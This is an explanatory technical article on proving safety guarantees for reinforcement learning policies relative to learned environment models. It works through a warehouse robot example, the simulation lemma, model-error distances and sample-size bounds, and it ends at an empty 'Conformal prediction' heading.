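# Guarantees for learned policies relative to learned models of their environment

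## What does it mean to guarantee a policy relative to a learned model?

A guarantee relative to a learned model is a mathematical proof that a decision-making system behaves acceptably inside a model of its environment that was learned from data. Such guarantees draw on reinforcement learning and formal verification. Reinforcement learning trains systems to act by rewarding good outcomes, and it often fits a predictive model of the environment along the way. Formal verification proves properties of programs and machines from a mathematical description of them, which engineers traditionally write by hand, for instance as equations of motion. A learned model extends verification to places where nobody can write the description, such as a busy warehouse floor, but the model may be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes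 a programme, guaranteed safe AI, that would extend such proofs to AI systems in general.

### States, actions and policies

For a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse, the *environment* is everything outside the decision-making system, including the floor, the shelves, the people and, by the usual convention, the robot's own motors. At each step the system observes a *state* s, such as the robot's position and whether the way ahead is clear, and takes an *action* a, such as driving forward. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and produces a *reward* r, a number that scores the step. A *policy* π is the rule that turns states into actions, and today it is often a neural network. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run, and J(π) is its average over many runs. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a run. For tasks with no natural end, a discount factor γ below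 1 multiplies each successive reward by a further factor of γ, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the rewards, a starting state and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s. The framework assumes that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook treats this assumption as a restriction on the state, not on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. A state that records the robot's aisle but not whether the forklifts are on shift would violate this assumption.

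In practice nobody knows P. Engineers can only estimate it by letting the robot act and recording what happens. This estimate, P̂, is called a *learned model*. The simplest way to make one is to count how often each next state followed each state and action.

The warehouse robot will serve as a worked example, with these figures:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| States | 10: nine situations on the floor, and a collision, which ends all progress |
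| Actions | 4: forward, left, right, wait |
| Horizon H | 100 steps per episode |
| Learned model P̂ | 40 rows, one per state and action, each with 10 probabilities |
| Failure under the given policy π, in the model | 1% of episodes |

A failure probability can be written as an expected return. If the robot receives a reward of 1 on the step when it enters the collision state and 0 on every other step, the return is 1 in an episode that fails and 0 otherwise, so J(π) is the failure probability. Any bound on the error in the expected return therefore applies to the failure probability too.

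For a table this small, a computer can derive the 1% exactly. Write u_k(s) for the chance that the robot has collided by the end of an episode with k steps left, starting from state s. With no steps left, u_0 is 1 in the collision state and 0 elsewhere. Each further step averages over what the model predicts:

u_k(s) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, π(s)) · u_{k−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′.

After 100 rounds the value at the starting state is 0.01. This calculation proves that, in the model, the policy meets the specification "fails in at most 1% of episodes", with no margin.

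### Why use a model

A model allows engineers to study failures without causing them. Tests with real knives or hot surfaces, for example, can endanger people and equipment. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after given movements. The team edited hazards into the starting images, ran policies inside the generated video and looked for unsafe behaviour. It later reproduced examples of that behaviour on the physical robot.

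Engineers can also test many policies in one model, including some that did not exist when the model was built. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight robot policies in a single learned video model. The 4,186 simulated runs took about 100 hours of high-end processor time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard from real robots.

A good ranking is still much weaker than a guarantee. The Gemini Robotics team's model also ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. If a model understated every success rate by 20 percentage points, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the real rates, but every one would be wrong. Understating success rates is fairly harmless for safety, but a high correlation cannot rule out overstating them by just as much.

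### The two links

Concluding something about the real robot requires both a proof that the policy meets its specification inside the model and evidence that the model is close to the world. The backward calculation above supplies only the proof, and a better proof would not show that the model is accurate. In the lecture *Introduction*, Katoen (2007) told students that any result from model checking, a standard method of automated verification, is "only as good as the model of the system". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda in which the verifier would certify both that the policy satisfies the specification and how well the model represents the environment.

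Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. The learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklift traffic there, and training steers the policy into the shortcut. This is an instance of *model exploitation*, where a policy scores well through the model's mistakes. To put numbers on this example, suppose that each trip through the shortcut carries a 10% risk of collision and that the robot made 20 trips while gathering data. The chance that all 20 went well is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. In that case, a model built by counting outcomes assigns the collision a probability of zero. A policy that takes the shortcut once per episode and is otherwise safe then provably has a failure probability of zero in the model, although the robot crashes in one episode out of ten in the warehouse.

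More trips would soon expose a 10% risk, but smaller risks can stay hidden for much longer. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) gives an example with three states. The policy moves from the start to a middle state, where each step has a small chance ε of reaching the target and otherwise leaves the system where it is. The policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but until the rare step appears in the data, the records look the same as those from a system where the target can't be reached. To certify the policy correctly with probability 1−δ, an algorithm needs at least log δ / log(1−ε) samples in the simplest version of the example. For ε of one in a million and δ of 5%, this is about three million. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, Akshay and colleagues conclude that no sample size calculated only from the number of states,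 the number of actions and δ can be enough. Knowing a lower limit on every nonzero probability makes it possible to calculate a sufficient sample size. The same arithmetic applies when the rare step leads to a collision instead of a target.

Collecting more data doesn't help when all of it comes from the wrong conditions. If the robot gathers data only at night, when the forklifts are parked, its engineers can't learn about the day shift from that data, even after a million trips.

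The second link failed in a physical experiment. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, fitted a motion model to a small racing car and used the geometry of a hallway to calculate the readings its LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, should give. They trained neural networks to steer in this model, then used a verification tool to prove that several of the networks would keep the car at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds from any start in a band 20 centimetres wide. One of the verified networks drove nine of ten runs without hitting a wall when the hallway's reflective surfaces were mostly covered, but crashed in all ten when they were uncovered. A laser ray that strikes a reflective surface may not return, so the sensor registers open space where there is a wall, and the sensor model did not include this case.

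A second verified network was safe in only two of ten runs in the uncovered hallway. Five more verified networks, trained with a different algorithm, were each safe in nine of ten. But two networks for which the tool never completed a proof were safe in eight of ten. With the reflections left out of the model, a proof was a poor guide to whether a car would crash. Ivanov and colleagues saw similar crashes in simulation when they deleted five laser rays around the corner, so the fault was easy enough to model after someone had seen it.

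Evidence for the second link is scarce for modern learned models. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that their designers aim for good prediction, while a safety claim also needs the assumptions and operating limits under which the prediction holds. Older simplified models of physical systems often came with an error bound that engineers could compute in advance for a particular query. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), there is no accepted way yet to provide such a bound for a neural network model.

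Each recorded step measures the model's error only at that step's state and action. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that if states vary continuously and the error can behave in any way between recorded points, a method that is never wrong must either decline to answer or return an arbitrarily wide range of places where the system could end up. A useful guarantee therefore requires some assumption about the error at unrecorded points, such as a limit on how fast it can change from one point to the next.

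### Failure probability and confidence level

Guarantees also differ in whether they allow failures. A *worst-case proof* covers every run, as the one for the racing car did within its model. A *bound on the failure probability* limits how often runs fail, for example to at most 1% of episodes. For a robot that works among people, a probability bound is usually the realistic choice. Someone can always step out from behind a shelf, and a model that allows for this will contain at least one run that ends badly.

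A *confidence level* is also a percentage, but it describes the statistical procedure that produced the bound. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a typical construction in *Dual-Frontier*. They form the set of all environments whose transition probabilities lie within a calculated distance of the frequencies observed in the recorded data, and prove that this set contains the true environment with probability at least 1−α. This probability reflects randomness in the data, since another round of data collection would have produced a different set.

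Suppose that α is 5% and that the warehouse robot fails in 3% of episodes in the worst environment in the set. The guarantee is then that, with 95% confidence, the policy fails in at most 3% of episodes. If a hundred teams followed the same procedure, each with its own data, we would expect about 95 or more of them to get a true bound. For the rest, the procedure puts no limit on the real failure rate.

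The two percentages have different consequences once the robot is at work. Over 10,000 episodes, a true bound of 3% means at most 300 failures on average, spread over the whole period. A false bound affects all 10,000 episodes together, because they all rely on the same data. Adding the two percentages gives the chance of failure in any given future episode, before anyone gathers the data, as at most 8%. But this combined figure hides the possibility that matters most to the operator, which is that a fleet of robots runs for a year on a false bound.

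Even a claim of certainty about a policy can come with a confidence level. Akshay and colleagues study whether a policy reaches its target with probability 1. Under their additional assumption, their algorithm finds a correct certificate for this property with probability at least 1−δ. A correct certificate guarantees the policy's success, so the confidence level applies only to whether the certificate is correct.

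### Measuring the distance between model and world

The distance in Zhu and colleagues' construction is the *total variation distance*, the most common measure of model error in this field. For two probability distributions P and Q it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event B:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(B) − Q(B)|, over all events B.

Suppose the robot is about to enter an aisle that may be clear or blocked. The model gives these outcomes probabilities of 99% and 1%, but the true probabilities are 97% and 3%. Each probability is off by two percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.02. With more than two outcomes, the distance is the largest difference in probability for any group of outcomes, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences for the individual outcomes. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions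 with no outcome in common. The warehouse robot's model has 40 such distances, one for each pair of state and action, and the largest is used as a single figure for the whole model. Errors in predicted rewards need a separate figure.

The measure is strict because it covers every event in the next step, including events that nobody thought to check. If the distance is 0.02, no event's probability can differ from the model's prediction by more than two percentage points. The measure is therefore also sensitive to differences that don't matter. If the model predicts that a robot will always park in the left of two identical bays, but it always parks in the right one, the distance is 1, the maximum, even though every prediction about collisions can still be exact. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen for every policy at once, and that the model can rank two nearly tied actions in the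 wrong order even when the distance is arbitrarily small.

The acceptable distance therefore depends on the quantity one wants to bound. In the aisle, an error of 0.02 triples the chance of a blockage. That error is also twice the failure probability that the robot's model predicts for an entire episode, and such errors can occur in each of the episode's 100 steps.

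## How does an error in the model weaken the guarantee?

The warehouse robot's policy provably fails in 1% of episodes in the model. Suppose engineers also know that, for every state and action, the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state is at most δ, which they would have to estimate from data. They can then turn the proof into a *transferred guarantee*, which holds in the real warehouse but allows a higher failure rate to account for the model's error.

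### Coupling the model to the world

The size of this allowance follows from a *coupling*, a way of drawing two random outcomes together so that they agree as often as possible. In the aisle example, where the model predicts a 1% chance of a blockage and the true chance is 3%, the two distributions share a probability of 0.97 for a clear aisle and 0.01 for a blocked one, or 0.98 in total. With probability 0.98, the modelled robot and the real one get the same outcome, drawn from this overlap. With the remaining probability of 0.02, the modelled robot finds the aisle clear and the real robot finds it blocked. Each robot still meets blocked aisles at its own correct rate, but their outcomes differ only 2% of the time. The same construction works for any two distributions, and the chance of a difference equals their total variation distance.

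Now run a modelled episode and a real episode side by side from the same starting state. While both are in the same state, the policy chooses the same action in both, and the coupling moves them to the same next state with probability at least 1−δ. After n steps, they have agreed throughout with probability at least (1−δ)^n. Once they separate, the real robot could do anything, so the bound counts every separation as a collision:

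P_real(failure) ≤ P_model(failure) + 1 − (1−δ)^n.

With an error of δ = 0.001 per step over n = 100 steps, (1−δ)^n is about 0.905. The bound on the real failure probability therefore rises from 1% to about 10.5% (1% plus 9.5%), making the guarantee roughly ten times weaker.

To meet the original specification of 1% in the real warehouse, the engineers must prove a lower failure rate in the model. With δ = 0.00005, the allowance for model error is about 0.5%, so a policy that provably fails in at most 0.5% of modelled episodes would be good enough. If episodes lasted 1,000 steps, δ would have to be ten times smaller to keep the same allowance.

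Many papers use the simpler allowance nδ, which is slightly larger and gives the robot a bound of 11%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses this form, capped at 1, and adds a separate term for errors in scoring the final state.

Bian and Abate (2017) proved in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* that no smaller allowance can be valid for every environment. In their example, one system stays in a safe state forever, while the other has a probability δ of moving to a different state at each step. If the model describes the first system, the world behaves like the second, and leaving the safe state leads to a failure, then the model predicts no failures, but the real failure probability after n steps is exactly 1−(1−δ)^n. For the robot, an example would be a hazard that is present at every step but missing from the model, such as a floor that is slightly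 slippery everywhere.

The allowance applies to any property of the first n steps, not only collisions. One example is "reaches the shelf without entering a blocked aisle". Bian and Abate also interpret the allowance as a limit on how well an observer can tell a modelled episode from a real one. If a coin toss decides which kind the observer sees and the allowance is 9.5%, even the best possible observer guesses correctly at most about 55% of the time.

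The comparison at each step has to cover every event. Some earlier definitions sorted similar states into groups and required only that the probabilities of whole groups agree to within δ. Bian and Abate construct two states that pass this weaker test for any δ above zero, although one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other never reaches it. In their construction, each state resembles its neighbour, but the small differences add up along a long row, so very different states end up in the same group.

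### The simulation lemma

A collision can happen only once per episode, but many specifications concern rewards that accumulate, such as the number of steps on which the robot makes progress. The standard result for these is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's discounted return in the model and in the real environment.

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let them be the same in the model and the world. Write V(s) for the policy's expected discounted return from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) for the same quantity in the model. Each value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. With a = π(s) and sums over all next states s′, this means

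V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′).

Subtracting these equations cancels the reward. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) then gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ e(s),

where e(s) = Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V̂(s′).

The quantity e(s) is the *one-step error*. It measures how much the average modelled value of the next state changes when the real distribution replaces the predicted one. The rest of the right-hand side is the original gap again, one real step later. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

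V(s₀) − V̂(s₀) = E[γ e(s₀) + γ² e(s₁) + γ³ e(s₂) + …],

where the average is over the paths s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the policy takes in the real environment. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) set out this derivation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. So far everything is exact, and the bound comes from limiting the size of e.

Since each reward is at most 1, V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Moving a share δ of the probability from the best next state to the worst therefore changes the average by at most δ/(1−γ). The weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1−γ). Multiplying the two gives the classical simulation lemma:

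|V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)| ≤ γδ / (1−γ)².

If the predicted rewards are also wrong by up to ε, this adds at most ε/(1−γ).

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears squared because a longer horizon adds steps on which the model can be wrong and also makes each mistake more harmful, since one mistake can forfeit all later rewards. Only the first effect applies to the failure probability. An episode fails at most once, so this probability never exceeds 1 and each step adds at most δ to the error. Over n steps, this gives the allowance nδ again.

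In an episode of fixed length, a model error near the end affects few remaining steps. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) adapts an earlier bound that weights the error at each step by the discounted number of steps remaining. Without discounting, the weights in an n-step episode fall from n−1 to 0, so an error of δ at every step gives a total of δn(n−1)/2.

Published versions of the lemma define δ differently, which matters when comparing them. Kearns and Singh's original condition limited the error in each transition probability separately, whereas later versions limit the error of the whole distribution. If all ten probabilities in a row of the robot's model are wrong by 0.01, the error is 0.01 by the original measure but 0.05 in total variation distance.

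### A tight version

The classical lemma can give an error bound larger than the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99, the return can't exceed 100, but the lemma allows an error of 198 when δ = 0.02. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain why in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The usual proof counts a full new error at every step, even for episodes in which an error has already occurred, so over many steps it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced.

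Their proof instead tracks how much the real and modelled distributions still overlap. As in the coupling argument, the overlap after t steps is at least (1−δ)^t. The overlapping part earns the same rewards in both, and the rest can differ by at most 1 per step. The gap is therefore at most the sum of γ^t (1 − (1−δ)^t) over all steps, which equals

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))).

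With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the classical bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and the new bound is about 50. The table lists both alongside the coupling bound for the robot, whose episodes last 100 steps.

| Error per step δ | Bound on the robot's real failure probability | Classical bound on the error in return (γ = 0.99) | Tight bound on the error in return (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
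| 0.001 | 10.5% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 64.4% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 87.7% | 198 | 66.4 |

The two bounds on the return are nearly equal for small errors, because the classical bound is the linear approximation of the tight one. The tight bound therefore improves most on the classical one where both are too large to be of much use. A guarantee with a small allowance still requires δ to be far below 1−γ.

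Lobel and Parr use an example much like Bian and Abate's to prove that their bound is tight. One system earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other has a probability δ at each step of moving permanently to a state that earns nothing. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the first has a value of 100 and the second about 50. A tighter bound has to use more information than γ and δ, such as where the model is wrong or what its errors lead to.

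### Errors on the states that the policy visits

The exact equation for the gap averages the one-step errors over the states that the policy visits, so a large error in a state the policy never reaches adds nothing to the gap.

Suppose the robot's model has an error of 0.1 in the row for driving into the shortcut and 0.0001 in each of the other 39 rows. If δ is the largest error, the coupling bound is practically 100%. Adding up the errors along the policy's real path gives a much tighter bound. If the policy never takes the shortcut, the errors total at most 0.01 over 100 steps, and the real failure probability is at most 2%. If it takes the shortcut once per episode, the errors total about 0.11, and the bound is about 12%.

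This also suits the way models learn. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, point out that the largest error over all states usually falls slowly as data accumulate, and that most learning algorithms reduce an average error instead. They trace the idea that a model needs to be accurate only very locally to Whitt (1978).

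Nobody knows which states a policy visits in the real environment until it has run there. In *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, training produces a long series of policies, and each would need fresh data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) therefore average the model's error over the states visited by an earlier reference policy. This adds a term to the bound that grows with the difference between the two policies and with the square of the effective horizon, so the substitution works only while the new policy stays close to the reference policy.

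The derivation also works if the model and the world swap roles. The average is then over the states that the policy visits in the model, which a computer can find without any new trips through the warehouse. But the engineers still need to know how wrong the model is in those states. If the policy takes the shortcut and nobody has measured the error there, neither version gives a usable number. The engineers need either real data from the places where the policy goes, most directly from running the policy itself, or a bound on the error that covers every state.

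A flawed model can also produce states that don't exist in the real environment. In Talvitie's example, a simple shooting game, the model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. The patch is too small to show a bullet approaching from below the target, so the model generates a garbled picture that never occurs in the game. Real data can't determine the reward for this picture, so a reward function that is perfect on every real state may give it any value. The simulation lemma still holds if all rewards stay between 0 and 1, because its bound already allows for the worst case in wrongly predicted states. But Talvitie found that planning could fail catastrophically even with a perfect reward function, while a reward function trained on the model's own flawed states could lead to good plans.

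### Alternatives to total variation

Designers usually train a model by maximising the probability it gives to the recorded data, which minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) rather than total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so guaranteeing a δ of 0.001 this way requires a divergence of at most two millionths. Because of the square root, reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 improves the bound on δ only by a factor of 10. Dann and colleagues argue that this makes the usual training method inefficient for control.

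As with the two parking bays, the total variation distance is 1 even if the robot always stops just one centimetre from the point the model predicts. The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for the size of the displacement. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, which is one centimetre here.

The Wasserstein distance can bound the gap in value if the value function is smooth. Suppose the modelled value V̂ changes by at most L per metre, a property called *Lipschitz continuity*, and the Wasserstein distance is at most w metres at every step. The one-step error is then at most Lw, and the total gap is at most γLw/(1−γ). Luo and colleagues prove a version of this for environments without randomness, with the prediction error averaged over the states the policy visits. With γ = 0.99, L = 5 and a displacement of one centimetre, the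 bound is about 5 out of 100, while the total variation bound gives no information.

Total variation gives the smaller bound when errors are rare but large. If the model is exact except for a 0.1% chance that the robot ends up 50 metres from the predicted place, the total variation distance is 0.001 and the Wasserstein distance is 5 centimetres. With the same γ and L, the classical simulation lemma limits the gap to 9.9, while the Wasserstein bound is about 25.

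The Wasserstein version suits stock control. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) consider a shop that orders goods using an estimated distribution of demand. The error in predicting tomorrow's stock equals the error in predicting demand, whatever the current stock and the order. If demand is always 100 units and the model predicts 101, the Wasserstein distance is one unit in every state, while the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The value function is smooth because each extra unit of stock changes the daily cost by a limited amount. But these daily changes add up over the effective horizon, so L contains a factor of 1/(1−γ) and the bound again depends on the square of the horizon.

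Safety problems often lack this smoothness. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot whose leg receives a small push. If the robot is close to losing its balance, the push can make it fall and lose all its later rewards. Similarly, one centimetre makes no difference to the warehouse robot in the middle of an aisle, but beside a shelf it can determine whether the robot collides. The constant L must be large enough to cover the steepest such change anywhere.

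*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safe value of L from the smoothness of the environment, the rewards and the policy, for environments without randomness. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference in states and actions, and L_π the largest factor by which the policy turns a difference in states into a difference in actions. The bound requires γL_f(1+L_π) < 1. For γ = 0.99, two nearby states must not move apart by more than about 1% per step once the policy has reacted to the difference. If differences shrink by 10% per step instead, one of the two factors of 100 in the squared horizon falls to about 9. The bound does not apply when the condition fails, and what happens then is an open question.

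Timor and colleagues also measured how loose their bound is. It held in all 525 test cases, as it must when its assumptions are met, but at the median it was about 29 times the real gap on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. In the worst cases on each benchmark, the real gap was about 99.9% of the bound. An allowance far larger than a typical system needs may therefore be necessary for a particular one, and engineers can't tell from the bound alone which kind of system they have.

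Using the one-step error e itself to measure model error avoids most of this looseness. In the aisle, the model understates the chance of a blockage by 0.02. If the robot's later risk of collision is 1.5% after a blockage and 1% otherwise, the one-step error is 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.0001. This *value-weighted error* is 1/200 of the total variation distance. For the two identical parking bays, it is zero. *Model approximation* shows that if this error, including the discount factor and any error in the reward, is at most m in every state, the total gap is at most m/(1−γ).

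For a given V̂, the value-weighted error never gives a larger bound than the other two distances, because both are used to bound it from above. Luo and colleagues prove that it stays the same when the states are relabelled or rescaled, whereas a distance in metres depends on the coordinates. It also lets a model leave out irrelevant details. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which a model can ignore without any error in the value.

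The value-weighted error, however, applies only to one policy and one reward function. It depends on V̂, which changes when engineers retrain the policy or decide to count near misses as failures, so they would have to evaluate the model's error again. A total variation bound that covers every state and action remains valid after either change.

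## How can the model's error be estimated from data?

Transferring a guarantee from the model to the real environment requires a value for δ, the largest total variation distance between the two. To estimate δ, engineers calculate how far the recorded frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities. The derivation is short when there are only a few states, but the estimate still needs a large number of samples. Continuous states also require either assumptions that the data can't confirm or a weaker measure of error.

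### Counting outcomes

Suppose the engineers can place the warehouse robot in any of its 10 states, make it take any of its 4 actions and record the next state. They do this n times for each of the 40 state-action pairs, and the learned model P̂ is the table of resulting frequencies. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of such a table.

Take one pair and one event, such as "the next state is a collision or a blocked aisle". Each sample either belongs to the event or doesn't, so the recorded frequency is an average of n independent ones and zeros. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance of a large miss:

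P(|frequency − true probability| > δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nδ²).

The total variation distance is the largest miss over all events, so the limit has to hold for every event at once. D possible next states form 2^D different events, and m pairs make m·2^D possible misses. The chance that at least one of them exceeds δ is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2m·2^D·exp(−2nδ²). Zhu and colleagues set this sum equal to α/2 and keep the other half of α for a similar bound on the rewards. Solving for δ gives

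δ = √((D log 2 + log(4m/α)) / (2n)),

with natural logarithms. With probability at least 1−α, every row of the table is within δ of the truth.

For the robot, with D = 10, m = 40 and α = 0.05, the numerator is about 15. An error of δ = 0.001 weakens the robot's guarantee from 1% to about 10.5%. Reaching that error takes 7.5 million samples per pair, or 300 million in total, which is nine and a half years of continuous driving at one sample per second. Reaching the error of 0.00005 that would preserve a 1% guarantee takes 120 billion samples in total.

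The number of samples needed is large mainly because it grows with 1/δ². Random fluctuations in a frequency shrink only with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided in general. To decide reliably whether a change of policy helps or harms by a margin γ, any method needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 1/γ². Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra samples. The table shows how the number of samples changes with the assumptions, with δ fixed at 0.001.

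| Case | Samples per pair | Samples in all |
|---|---|---|
| The robot as described | 7.5 million | 300 million |
| 99.95% confidence instead of 95% | 9.8 million | 392 million |
| 100 states instead of 10 | 40 million | 16 billion |
| Only 3 known next states possible for each pair | 5.1 million | 203 million |
| The same random disturbance for all pairs | not applicable | 5.7 million |
| One predicted outcome per pair, and no deviations recorded | 6,700 | 267,000 |

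Knowing which outcomes are impossible helps only a little, but knowing that different pairs share the same randomness helps much more. If the only uncertainty is how far the wheels slip, and the slip has the same ten possible values and probabilities everywhere, then data from every trip can be pooled into one estimate. The shop can likewise pool its demand data, since demand doesn't depend on the stock. But if the concrete by the loading dock is often wet, the pooled estimate of slip will be an average that is wrong both there and elsewhere.

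The last row of the table applies when the model predicts a single next state for each state-action pair. The total variation distance is then the probability of any other outcome. If that probability is δ, the chance that n samples all go as predicted is (1−δ)^n, and reducing this to α/m takes about log(m/α)/δ samples. Because this number grows with 1/δ instead of 1/δ², machines that nearly always behave as predicted can be checked with far fewer samples, although a single recorded deviation requires more data.

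With this much data, the engineers get a *uniform bound*, which holds for every policy at once, so they can retrain the policy without collecting more. They can also replace the table with another model, such as a neural network, whose error is at most its distance from the table plus δ. Zhu and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, where they compared 200 pairs of policies and chose each comparison based on earlier results. A shared bound required 664 real samples, compared with 350,400 without sharing.

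Samples are hard to collect in a real warehouse because nobody can step in front of a moving robot 7.5 million times. If the engineers only record ordinary driving, they will get plenty of data on common situations and very little on rare ones. The formula at least reflects this imbalance when it uses a separate n for each pair. After the robot's 20 uneventful trips through the shortcut, the error bound for that row is 0.61, so the true collision risk of 10% is well within it.

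### When no state occurs twice

If the state includes the robot's exact position and speed, the robot will almost never be in the same state twice. Each pair then has at most one sample, and the formula gives a useless bound above 1.

A better formula can't fix this without further assumptions. For example, suppose a robot in one warehouse drives a metre and slips by a random amount of up to a centimetre. In another warehouse, each starting position has its own fixed slip, unrelated to the slips at neighbouring positions. As long as no position recurs, the records from the two warehouses look the same. A model that predicts a random slip is exact in the first warehouse. In the second, its total variation distance from the truth is 1, because each position has only one possible outcome and the model gives any single outcome a probability of zero.

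The usual remedy is to assume that nearby states behave similarly. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function that builds in this assumption. Engineers choose a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related. The method then uses the recorded data to calculate a best estimate μ(z) of the function at every point z, and a standard deviation σ(z) that is small near the data and grows away from it. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) applies this to model error by writing the next state as h(z) + g(z), where z is the state and action together, h is a known physical model and g is h's error. The Gaussian process learns g from the differences between h's predictions and the recorded outcomes.

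The standard deviation σ(z) is not yet a bound. To turn it into one, most papers limit how large and how jagged g can be, using a number B called a norm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1−α, at all points at once,

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z), where β = B + 4R √(τ + 1 + log(1/α)).

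Here R is the size of the measurement noise and τ measures how much can be learned about g from the recorded data. With B = 2, R = 0.1, τ = 20 and α = 0.05, β is about 4. The model's error is then at most 2 centimetres where σ(z) is half a centimetre.

The weak point is B, which has to come from engineering judgement because any finite set of records is compatible with functions of arbitrarily large norm. If the true value of B in this example is 10, then β should be 12, and the smaller bound may fail with no sign of it in the data. A patch of oil with a sharp edge can make g jagged and so increase its norm. An alternative is to assume that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process, which replaces B with an assumption about the function's origin.

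A controller can use such a bound as a safety margin. In a test in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the controller subtracts the full error bound, which holds with probability 99.9%, from the predicted next state and takes only actions that still satisfy the safety limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead draws many candidate functions from the Gaussian process and requires a plan to be safe for all of them. With enough draws, at least one is very probably close to the true function everywhere, but a formal guarantee can require a large number of draws.

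Both methods become harder to use as the number of dimensions grows. The test system has a one-dimensional state, and under its kernel, values are closely related only over distances of about 0.07. A grid with that spacing has 57 points on an interval of length 4, and about 34 billion in a six-dimensional box with sides of that length.

Before the simulation lemma can be applied, a bound on g must also be converted into a bound on distributions. If the model is wrong only about the centre of the random noise, by η, the Wasserstein distance is at most η. The total variation distance depends on how wide the noise is. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre, a small error of η centimetres gives a total variation distance of about 0.4η. To reach δ = 0.001, the engineers would need to know the centre to within about 0.025 millimetres.

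### Bounding an average error

Engineers can also bound the average Wasserstein distance from above without assuming smoothness. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average displacement over all pairings of predicted and real outcomes, so any particular pairing gives an upper bound. For each recorded step, engineers have the model predict the next state once and measure the distance between the prediction and the recorded next state. The expected value of this distance is at least the average Wasserstein distance over the states in the data, and no state has to occur twice.

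Suppose 10,000 independent steps give an average gap of 1.2 centimetres, and the robot is too slow for any gap to exceed 50 centimetres. Hoeffding's inequality adds an allowance of 0.6 centimetres, so the average Wasserstein distance is at most 1.8 centimetres with 95% confidence. Collecting 10,000 steps takes a morning, whereas the table would take nine and a half years.

This estimate is easy to obtain, but it can be far too high. If the real slip is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one centimetre, a perfect model still misses by 1.1 centimetres on average, because two independent draws from the same distribution rarely match. The estimate can also hide local errors. A miss of 50 centimetres on one step in a thousand adds only half a millimetre to the average, even though that step may be the one beside the shelf. Steps from the same episode aren't independent, so engineers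 should use one step from each episode or treat each episode as a single observation. The average also may not hold for the states that a new policy visits.

### Conformal prediction

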